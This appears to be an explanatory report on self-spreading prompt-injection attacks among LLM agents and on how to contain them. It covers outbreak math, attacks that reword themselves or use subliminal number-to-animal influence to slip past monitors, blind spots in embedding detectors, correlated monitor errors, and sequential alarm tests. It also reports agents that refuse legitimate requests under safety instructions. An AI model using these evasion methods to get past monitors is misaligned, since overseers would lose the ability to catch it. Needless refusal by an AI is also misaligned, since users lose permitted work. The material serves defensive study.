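A milder example shows how the average misleads. Suppose a detector catches 95% of the copies of nine variants and 45% of the copies of the tenth, which again averages 90%. The nine variants have an *R* of 0.15 and the tenth has an *R* of 1.65. Starting from one agent infected with a random variant, the average number of new infections at hop *h* is

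0.9 × 0.15ʰ + 0.1 × 1.65ʰ.

At the first hop this is 0.3, exactly as the average detection rate predicts. By the tenth hop it is 15, while an *R* of 0.3 would have given about 0.000006. Nearly every copy still circulating is then the less visible variant. To stop every outbreak, the filter therefore has to satisfy

*R*₀ × (1 − *d*ₘᵢₙ) < 1,

where *d*ₘᵢₙ is the detection rate for the least visible variant.

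Repeated checks still help in this milder case, provided the misses within each variant are random. Two checks lower the tenth variant's *R* to 0.91. Removing the sender at the first alarm lowers it further, to 0.37, because removal needs a detection rate of only 23%. But removal does nothing against a variant that never triggers an alarm, so the infected agent keeps writing and can eventually infect all ten colleagues.

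### How a contained outbreak can escape

Agents can also create new variants by rewording the attack as they pass it on. Even an outbreak below the threshold gives them some opportunities to do this. Each seed leads to an average of

*R*/(1 − *R*)

further transmissions, which is the average outbreak size without the first agent. The table assumes that each one has a 1% chance of producing a variant that the detector always misses.

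| *R* | Transmissions per seed | Escaping variants per 1,000 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 90 |
| 0.96 | 24 | 240 |

That is about 1.5% per seed when *R* is 0.6 and 9% when it is 0.9. The 9% is the average number of escapes per seed, and a few large outbreaks would produce several escapes each, so the chance of at least one escape is closer to 6.5%.

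In the office that receives 100 malicious emails a day, with the 80% filter, six agents a day are infected from outside and nine more by colleagues, so a variant escapes about once every eleven days. With a 70% filter, nine agents a day are infected from outside and 81 more by colleagues, and a variant escapes almost daily. Both filters keep *R* below 1, but the weaker one gives the attack nine times as many chances to change.

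These figures may be too low because they count only successful transmissions. If the sender rewords the attack while writing, a changed copy can get through where the filter would have blocked an unchanged one. With a 1% chance of escape for each copy sent, the 80% filter would allow 7.5 escapes per 100 seeds instead of 1.5.

The 1% is only an illustration. The true figure depends on how agents reword attacks, and on whether the reworded versions still work.

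### Exact copies and reworded ones

Rewording often weakened the ideologies that Papadopoulos and colleagues sent along chains of agents. Agents merged the ideology with the helpful personality already described in their identity files, and often retold it in a form that other agents would find more acceptable. For example, an early message about American dominance turned into a remark about the hardware and software that the agents ran on.

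The researchers also took ideologies that had spread in the coding team and tried them in the chain. Three lasted ten hops, but the infected agents' answers to questions showed only weak signs of the original ideology, and these became weaker along the chain. A reworded attack may get past a detector but no longer do what the attacker wanted.

Rewording can also improve an attack. In a separate experiment, the researchers ran their four action attacks for 20 hops, deleting everything except the identity file between meetings. All four attacks survived. Altered versions of the attacks that tagged a programmer's work or deleted files soon died out, and most surviving copies matched the original. The installation attack kept only part of its text. The cryptocurrency attack split into two groups, one of which no longer resembled the original.

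When the researchers tested the surviving versions for one more hop, some versions of the cryptocurrency and installation attacks spread better than the originals. No detector was running, so the experiment favoured versions that spread well over versions that are hard to detect. With a detector running, the hard-to-detect versions would have an advantage too.

The attacker therefore faces a trade-off. Exact copying preserves the message but makes it easy to recognise, while rewording makes the copies harder to match but damages some of them. If a share *φ* of the reworded copies still works, and the detector misses all of them, then

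*R* = *R*₀ × *φ*.

The outbreak dies out if *φ* is below 1/*R*₀. In the running example, the attack grows only if more than a third of the reworded copies still work, even when the detector misses all of them.

Hiding the instruction to spread may especially weaken an attack. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that their successful attacks had to make this instruction explicit and central, because agents otherwise stopped passing the attack on. In searches against the most resistant agents, a version of the cryptocurrency attack with a subtler instruction spread from one agent to the next about 5% of the time. At that rate, an infected agent would have to meet more than 20 others to keep the outbreak going. Their search was unlikely to find subtle attacks, though, so better hidden ones may exist.

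### When malicious messages resemble ordinary ones

Some detectors consistently miss certain attacks because of how they work. G-Safeguard and BlindGuard, for example, look for agents whose messages have unusual embeddings. *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (Zhang, Zheng and Chen, ICML, 2026) studies what happens when malicious messages have nearly the same embeddings as harmless ones.

The separation rate is the share of malicious messages whose embeddings are at least a distance *c* from those of every harmless message. If the rate is high, a detector can easily tell the two apart. But training on these examples can leave the detector with a boundary far from the harmless messages, and it will accept any message in between, including malicious ones.

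The paper's theorem gives the minimum width of this zone. Suppose the detector gives each message a score and accepts scores of zero or more. Every harmless message scores at least *γ*, and moving one unit of distance changes the score by at most *L*. A message within a distance

*γ*/*L*

of a harmless one can then score at most *γ* lower, so its score can't fall below zero and the detector accepts it. If *γ* is 2 and *L* is 10, the detector misses every attack within 0.2 of a harmless message.

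Checking such a message again with the same detector gives the same result. An exact copy has the same embedding, and a reworded copy with a similar meaning will often have a nearby one. The theorem doesn't determine how wide the zone is in any real detector, or how many working attacks fall inside it.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing an obvious attack with three whose messages were closer to normal. Teams of agents answered multiple-choice questions while attackers argued for wrong answers. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly by teams running Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now old model.

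| Defence | Obvious attack | Average of three less obvious attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 39% |
| G-Safeguard | 42% | 39% |
| Confidence scores | 62% | 53% |

G-Safeguard doubled the team's accuracy against the obvious attack but made almost no difference against the others. Results were less consistent on other tasks. With the same model, G-Safeguard raised accuracy under the less obvious attacks from 59% to 67% on maths problems, but lowered it from 38% to 23% on reasoning problems. With Qwen3-4B, another small model, it brought accuracy on the maths problems almost back to normal. Similar embeddings therefore defeat this kind of detector only in some cases.

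To address this, the paper uses the model's confidence as a second signal. As a language model writes, it assigns probabilities to the possible next words or word fragments. The defence measures how uncertain the model was at its least certain points, then either blocks low-confidence messages or labels them so that other agents give them less weight. AcMAS also uses information that isn't in the text, by reading a model's activations.

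The comparison favours confidence scores because the attacks were designed to weaken only embedding detectors. In general, a detection rate measured on fixed attacks overstates how well a detector will do against an attacker who adapts to it.

Confidence may also be a poor way to detect attacks that copy themselves. An attacker arguing for a wrong answer may have to improvise, which could lower the model's confidence. But an infected agent that repeats a block of text word for word has little uncertainty. The experiments didn't include this kind of attack.

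Both signals became less useful as the discussion continued. Zhang and colleagues scored each on a scale where 1 means perfect separation of malicious and honest agents and 0.5 is no better than chance. Against the less obvious attacks, the embedding signal fell from 0.60 to 0.50 over three rounds, and the confidence signal fell from 0.83 to 0.55. Honest agents had started repeating what the attackers wrote, so their messages no longer looked different from the attackers' messages. Blocking low-confidence messages from the first round kept the confidence signal at 0.75 in the third round.

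The signals also faded faster when more agents could talk to each other. The attackers got their chosen answer in 18% of cases when agents formed a chain and in 48% when every agent could message all the others. A missed message can therefore make later checks less reliable, even if the detector hasn't changed.

### Influence that doesn't appear in the text

A monitor that reads messages can detect an attack only if the messages contain something it recognises. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could steer others towards something without naming it.

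The researchers ran conversations along a chain of six agents, all using the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. They told the first agent to favour a particular number and pass on its enthusiasm. The number had no obvious connection to anything else, but the model associated it with an animal, such as a lion. They then asked each agent for its favourite animal. They discarded the few conversations in which an agent had named the associated animal.

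Talking about any number could change the agents' answers, so the researchers also ran conversations about random numbers. Compared with these, the numbers linked to lions made the first agent name a lion 20 times as often on average, and the sixth agent twice as often. Of the ten animals they tested, the effect was still statistically significant for six at the fourth agent and three at the sixth.

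The researchers also looked for numbers that made the model more or less truthful. After a conversation among three agents, the first agent's accuracy on a test of common misconceptions was on average 1 percentage point lower with numbers chosen to reduce truthfulness than with numbers chosen to increase it. For the third agent, the difference was 0.4 points. A direct instruction to behave badly lowered the model's accuracy much more, from 79% to 63%.

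A filter that searched these conversations for lions would have a detection rate of zero at every hop. Weckbecker and colleagues conclude that this kind of influence can evade both content monitors and rewording. But the influence weakened as it travelled, and an outbreak can keep growing only if newly infected agents are about as contagious as earlier ones. The number was also visible, so a monitor for repeated text might flag it without identifying why agents keep mentioning it.

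Models differ in which numbers they associate with which animals, so a team that mixes models might interrupt the influence, though the researchers didn't test a mixed team. They also gave the first agent its preference through its standing instructions, which an outsider usually can't edit. The study is better evidence that message monitors can have a complete blind spot than that attackers can currently use one to spread serious harm.

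### Adding a different kind of detector

The obvious response is to add another detector that makes different mistakes. How much this helps depends on how often both miss the same message. If each misses a share *m* of attacks and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, the chance that both miss is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

If two detectors each catch 90% of attacks, both will miss 1% of attacks if their misses are independent and 10% if they miss the same attacks. If their misses have a correlation of 0.77, both will miss about 8%, so the second detector adds very little.

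Different language models can make very similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to share more of their errors. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Buying monitors from two suppliers therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent.

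How the firm combines the verdicts also matters, because a majority of monitors can outvote the only one that detects an attack. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Acting on any single alarm prevents monitors from being outvoted but produces more false alarms.

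These studies tested forecasts and knowledge questions, so their figures can't be used as error correlations for attack detectors. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026), a preprint, tested AI monitors that approve payments. The main experiment used 12 small language models from four families, and each monitor read one of three sources of evidence. Attacks that reliably got a monitor to approve a fraudulent payment came through one of the sources and fooled only monitors that read it.

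In the building firm, three monitors that all read the supplier's email would add little protection if that email were forged. A monitor that checks the bank details against the firm's own records would add more, even if it used a weaker model. In Zanolini's tests, requiring approval from monitors that read at least two different sources was as safe as the best vote-counting rule and blocked fewer correct payments.

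But no combination of the 12 monitors could withstand every attack in the tests. At least one combination could after Zanolini added an ordinary program that compared payment details and wasn't affected by persuasive text. The study covered payments that monitors could check against independent records. It didn't cover attacks that spread between agents. For a malicious rule in an agent's memory, the closest equivalent to such a record would be a list of the owner's instructions.

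The added detector has to catch enough copies of the variants that the existing detector always misses, but it doesn't have to be very good overall. In the running example, it must catch 67% of those copies if the firm only filters, or 23% if the firm removes an agent at the first alarm. The new detector's misses must be random from copy to copy. If it always catches some of the hidden variants and never catches the rest, the rest can still spread freely.

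### After the first catch

A firm can also update its detector once it has found a new variant. If agents copy that variant closely, the updated detector should catch the copies too.

Even a very weak detector could provide that first catch. Suppose it catches 1% of the copies of a variant with an *R* of about 3. After 13 infected agents have each written to ten colleagues, there is a 73% chance that it has raised at least one alarm. After 40 have, the chance is 98%. If someone takes that one alarm seriously and the firm searches its logs and memory files for similar text, it can find infected agents that the detector missed.

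If agents reword the attack, a rule broad enough to catch the next version may also catch harmless messages. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect that small changes to their warning will stop attacks that get around it, because an attack that spreads must include some request to pass it on. They haven't tested this against a series of attacks and updates.

If the detector misses every copy of a variant, the first sign of the attack has to come from another source. In the building firm, infected agents send invoices to an outside address. A rule that blocks unapproved addresses could expose the attack no matter how its wording changes, but only after an agent has tried to send an invoice.

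## What do false alarms cost?

Each detector a firm adds to catch attacks that another misses also raises false alarms of its own. Suppose a check wrongly flags 1.5% of harmless messages, the rate reported for Virtual Donkey. If the firm checks 20 of a healthy agent's messages a day, the chance of at least one false alarm that day is 1 − 0.985²⁰, or 26%. A firm that removes agents at the first alarm would remove a healthy one about once every 67 harmless messages it checks.

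The amount of working time lost to false alarms depends on how long each removal lasts. At 20 messages a day, each healthy agent gets a false alarm every three or four working days. If cleaning takes a full working day, the agent is out of service 23% of the time. If a program can restore it from a trusted copy in 15 minutes, that falls to about 1%.

Extra checks cause more false alarms. In an earlier example, fourteen weak, independent monitors together caught 95% of attacks. If each had a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, together they would also flag 19% of harmless messages.

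Blocking one action does much less harm than removing an agent. In *ORBIT*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) ran teams of GPT-5.4 agents on software repairs while a weaker model, GPT-5 Nano, checked each action. The monitor blocked at least one legitimate action in 14 of 50 harmless tasks. The agents then tried another approach, and the share of repairs they completed didn't change measurably.

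The researchers also tested the monitor on teams with one compromised agent, which tried to slip security flaws into the code. The agent succeeded in 72% of runs without the monitor and 12% with it. Raising the alarm threshold cut false blocks on harmless tasks from 27 to 3, but increased the attack's success rate to 30%. A firm that removes agents at the first alarm might accept that tradeoff, because removal can work with a low detection rate. The figures aren't enough to decide this, though, because they cover whole tasks and an attack that doesn't copy itself.

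### When nearly every alarm is false

Suppose one message in 10,000 is malicious and the monitor catches 95% of malicious messages. For every 10,000 messages, it raises an average of 0.95 correct alarms and about 150 false ones, so only 0.6% of its alarms are correct. An office with 500 messages a day would average one malicious message every 20 working days. If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, staff would spend about 25 hours on false alarms in that time.

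The share of correct alarms depends on the detection rate *d*, the false-alarm rate *f* and the base rate *p*, which is the share of messages that are malicious:

*pd*/(*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

| Malicious messages | *d* = 95%, *f* = 1.5% | *d* = 60%, *f* = 1.5% | *d* = 60%, *f* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 4% | 38% |
| 1 in 100 | 39% | 29% | 86% |
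| 1 in 10 | 88% | 82% | 99% |

When attacks are rare, alarms from a detector that misses 40% of attacks but seldom raises false alarms are far more likely to be real than alarms from one that misses 5% but raises false alarms more often.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson gives the example of a small site with a conventional computer network that logs a million records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be correct. He expected staff to start ignoring alarms long before there were too many to handle. There were no experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on studies of people who run power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most operators stop trusting a device by the time half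 its alarms are false.

The base rate rises during an outbreak. If one message in ten comes from an infected agent, 88% of the alarms from the 95% detector are correct. But the first few correct alarms are the most useful for containment, and they arrive when nearly all the others are false. By the time most alarms are correct, staff may have stopped reading them.

### Waiting for a second alarm

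In conventional networks, acting on every alarm is expensive when attackers are rare, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes this dilemma and proposes policies based on waiting times.

An infected agent that attaches its rule to every message should set off repeated alarms, while a healthy agent's false alarms should be scattered. A firm can therefore count alarms for each sender. The table covers five messages from one agent, assuming a detector with a *d* of 60%, an *f* of 1.5% and independent errors.

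| Alarms required in five checks | Infected agents caught | Healthy agents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 7.3% |
| 2 | 91% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 68% | 0.003% |

Requiring two alarms turns a mediocre detector into a good one, but an infected agent can send more messages before the firm removes it.

However, false alarms may not be independent. The building firm's accounts agent writes about payments all day, so a monitor that looks for suspicious payment instructions could flag it repeatedly. Suppose one agent in ten has a false-alarm rate of 15% and the others have none, so the average is still 1.5%. The two-alarm rule then flags 1.6% of healthy agents per five messages instead of 0.2%, and the flagged agents always come from the same tenth.

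False blocks seem to cluster this way in the results from Hagag and colleagues. Their monitor's 27 false blocks fell in 14 harmless tasks, compared with about 21 if the blocks had been scattered at random. Some of the clustering may come from agents retrying a blocked action in a similar way.

A firm could set a higher alarm threshold just for an agent like this. But the accounts agent is also the one an attacker most wants to reach, so making the monitor less sensitive there could cause it to miss dangerous attacks.

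### Sequential tests

Counting alarms in batches of five is a crude version of sequential testing, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. A sequential test examines evidence as it arrives and stops once there is enough to decide. It keeps a running likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the results fit an infected agent than a healthy one.

With the 60% detector, the ratio starts at 1 and changes after each check:

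- an alarm multiplies it by 0.6/0.015 = 40;
- a check with no alarm multiplies it by 0.4/0.985 ≈ 0.41.

The firm chooses two limits for the ratio, removing the agent if the ratio rises above the upper one and clearing it if the ratio falls below the lower one. If the firm wants to catch 99% of infected agents and remove at most about 0.1% of healthy ones, Wald's formulas put the limits at 0.99/0.001 = 990 and 0.01/0.999 ≈ 0.01. Alarms on the first two checks raise the ratio to 1,600, so the firm removes the agent. With a silent check between the two alarms, the ratio is only about 650 and the test continues. Six silent checks at the start clear the agent.

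*AgentAssay* (2026) uses the method to test whether an agent still performs as well as it should. It cites the classical result that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. This result assumes that the two rates are known and the observations are independent.

The base rate still matters. If one agent in 1,000 is infected, a likelihood ratio of 1,600 means this agent has a 62% chance of being infected. After a single alarm, the chance is only 4%.

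*Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) used the method to spot outside computers probing a network for weaknesses. *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections* (Schechter, Jung and Berger, 2004) adapted it to computers inside the network. The adapted test looked at attempts to contact new addresses, which usually succeed for a healthy computer and usually fail for a worm that tries addresses blindly.

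A computer may be healthy for months before a worm infects it, and evidence from those months can hide the change. Worm detectors have to handle this problem, and so do detectors for agents. In the office example, five checks without an alarm lower the ratio to 0.011. If the agent is then infected, it takes four alarms in a row, instead of two, to pass the upper limit.

Schechter and colleagues fixed this by never letting the ratio fall below 1, so that past good behaviour can't offset new alarms. They proved that this gives the same verdict as starting from the latest result and working backwards. But the test never permanently clears a healthy agent, so it will eventually flag one by mistake.

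*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer method that sets the false-alarm rate for a whole run instead of a single check. It starts with a model that scores each step an agent takes. The method learns how the sequence of scores differs between successful and unsuccessful runs, without assuming that successive scores are independent. It then finds the highest level of suspicion each successful run reached and sets the alarm threshold high enough that few of those runs would have triggered it.

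A firm could do the same with records of healthy agents' working days. To be 95% confident that no more than 1% of healthy days will produce an alarm, it would need at least 299 records. For a limit of 0.1%, it would need nearly 3,000. The guarantee holds only if future work resembles the records. The experiments tested whether agents would get a task right, not whether they were under attack.

More elaborate tests aren't always better for containment. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared E-valuator with a single fixed threshold, also calibrated over whole runs. On maths problems and harmful conversations, the threshold was competitive at catching failures and raised its alarms earlier. A firm trying to stop an outbreak might prefer the earlier alarms even if the threshold catches slightly fewer attacks, because every message sent before the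 alarm can infect another agent.

### Slowing an agent before removing it

While the evidence is unclear, a firm can restrict an agent without removing it. Schechter and colleagues paired their test with a limit on new contacts, because a fast worm could otherwise reach thousands of machines before the test had enough results.

"Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections" criticised an earlier limit, the virus throttle, which let a computer contact about one new address per second and queued the rest. A web page with images from ten different servers could trigger the throttle. Mail servers regularly need more than one new contact per second, so they would overflow the queue and be unable to make any new contacts. The paper proposed a limit that adjusts to each computer's behaviour. It treats every new contact as a likely failure until a reply arrives, and allows more contacts when earlier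 ones succeed.

A uniform limit on agents would have the same flaw, because the busiest agents would reach it first. A firm could instead restrict an agent only after an alarm, for example by stopping the accounts agent from making payments while still letting it read invoices. That would limit the damage, but the agent could still infect others.

Slowing the agent's messages wouldn't lower *R* by itself if the firm still waited for a second alarm, but it would give a person or a slower program time to investigate.

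Holding messages is more effective. Suppose the firm blocks the first flagged message, then holds the agent's next four until the monitor has checked them. If the monitor flags any, the firm removes the agent and deletes the held messages. Otherwise, the firm releases them. The table compares this with two simpler responses, for the 60% detector and one reader per message.

| Response | *R* at *a* = 0.3 | *R* at *a* = 1 | Messages between wrongful removals |
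|---|---|---|---|
| Remove at the first alarm | 0.20 | 0.67 | 67 |
| Block the flagged message, and remove the agent at an alarm on any of the next four | 0.41 | 1.35 | 1,200 |
| As above, but hold the next four until the monitor has checked them | 0.24 | 0.79 | 1,200 |

If every reader adopts the attack, waiting for a second alarm without holding messages lets the outbreak grow. Holding messages while waiting keeps *R* below 1 and causes one-eighteenth as many wrongful removals as removing agents at the first alarm.

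The drawback is delay. At one message every 24 minutes, the first held message would wait over an hour for the other three. An agent that needed a reply before it could continue might never send those three, so the firm would need a time limit, after which a person or a stronger monitor would examine the queued messages.

A stronger monitor could also check every flagged message immediately. If the first monitor has a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, the stronger one would check only about one harmless message in 67. If the stronger monitor catches 90% of the attacks passed to it, wrongly flags 1.5% of the harmless messages, and makes errors independently of the first, the share of alarms that are correct rises from 0.6% to 28% when one message in 10,000 is malicious. But the errors may not be independent, since a harmless message that one monitor flags may well be flagged by the other.

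### The multi-agent security tax

Making agents more suspicious can do similar harm, because they may refuse legitimate requests. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, measured this in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. A project manager assigned work to specialists, one of which controlled a robot. After normal work began, the researchers sent a malicious instruction to one of five other agents. The attack succeeded if it led an agent to make the robot cause an explosion.

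The researchers tried four defences:

- passive instructions told agents to beware of suspicious messages;
- active instructions also told them to warn other agents;
- passive "vaccines" gave each agent a false memory of having refused a malicious request;
- active vaccines gave it a false memory of having refused and warned the others.

The study tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and two versions of GPT-4o, all long outdated. Each combination of model and defence had 36 runs, with 12 different attacks. A separate experiment measured how many harmless but unusual requests the agents followed. The table shows averages over the five models.

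| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Unusual harmless requests followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The safety instructions made agents much less cooperative. In the most extreme case, active instructions stopped every explosion with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, but the share of unusual requests the model followed fell from 92% to 17%. The vaccines reduced cooperation very little on average, and the active vaccine also prevented the most explosions. The paper's claim that defences tend to reduce cooperation therefore applies to the instructions but not to the vaccines.

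Results also differed between models. Both kinds of instruction made explosions more common with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the passive vaccine didn't help GPT-4o mini.

*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) uses "multi-agent security tax" more broadly, to mean that stronger controls and monitoring reduce harm but make collaboration less efficient. Peigné and colleagues didn't test monitoring, and they acknowledge that following odd requests is only a rough measure of how well agents work together. An agent that rejects half of all unusual requests might still do routine work normally.

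No one appears to have published a replication on newer models. The closest later test, by Hagag and colleagues, measured completed work instead of willingness to follow odd requests. Security instructions didn't measurably reduce the work that GPT-5.4 agents completed, but they also didn't measurably protect against a compromised teammate.

A different defence did clearly make agents less effective. It used a separate model to summarise everything the agents' tools returned and remove any malicious instructions. The share of repairs that agents completed fell by 9.2 percentage points, probably because the summaries left out useful details. Agents would lose such details on every task, even when nobody was attacking them.

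### The price of checking every message

Researchers have published little about how much money monitoring costs or how much delay it adds. The running times reported for AcMAS and Backward Propagation Detection were modest, but they leave out the time people spend on alarms.

Schirmer and colleagues note that monitoring with a separate language model adds a second pass through a model at every step, but they don't say how much compute this takes. The amount depends mainly on the size of the monitoring model and how much text it reads. Reading one message takes little compute, but rereading an agent's whole history after every message takes more as the history grows.

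They also tried a signal that takes almost no extra compute: the probabilities that the original model had already assigned to its own words. On maths problems, with the false-alarm rate set at about 30%, this signal caught around half of the wrong answers, compared with over 90% for a separate checking model. It could still help decide which messages go to a better monitor that needs more compute, but an attack that the signal never flags would then skip that monitor too.
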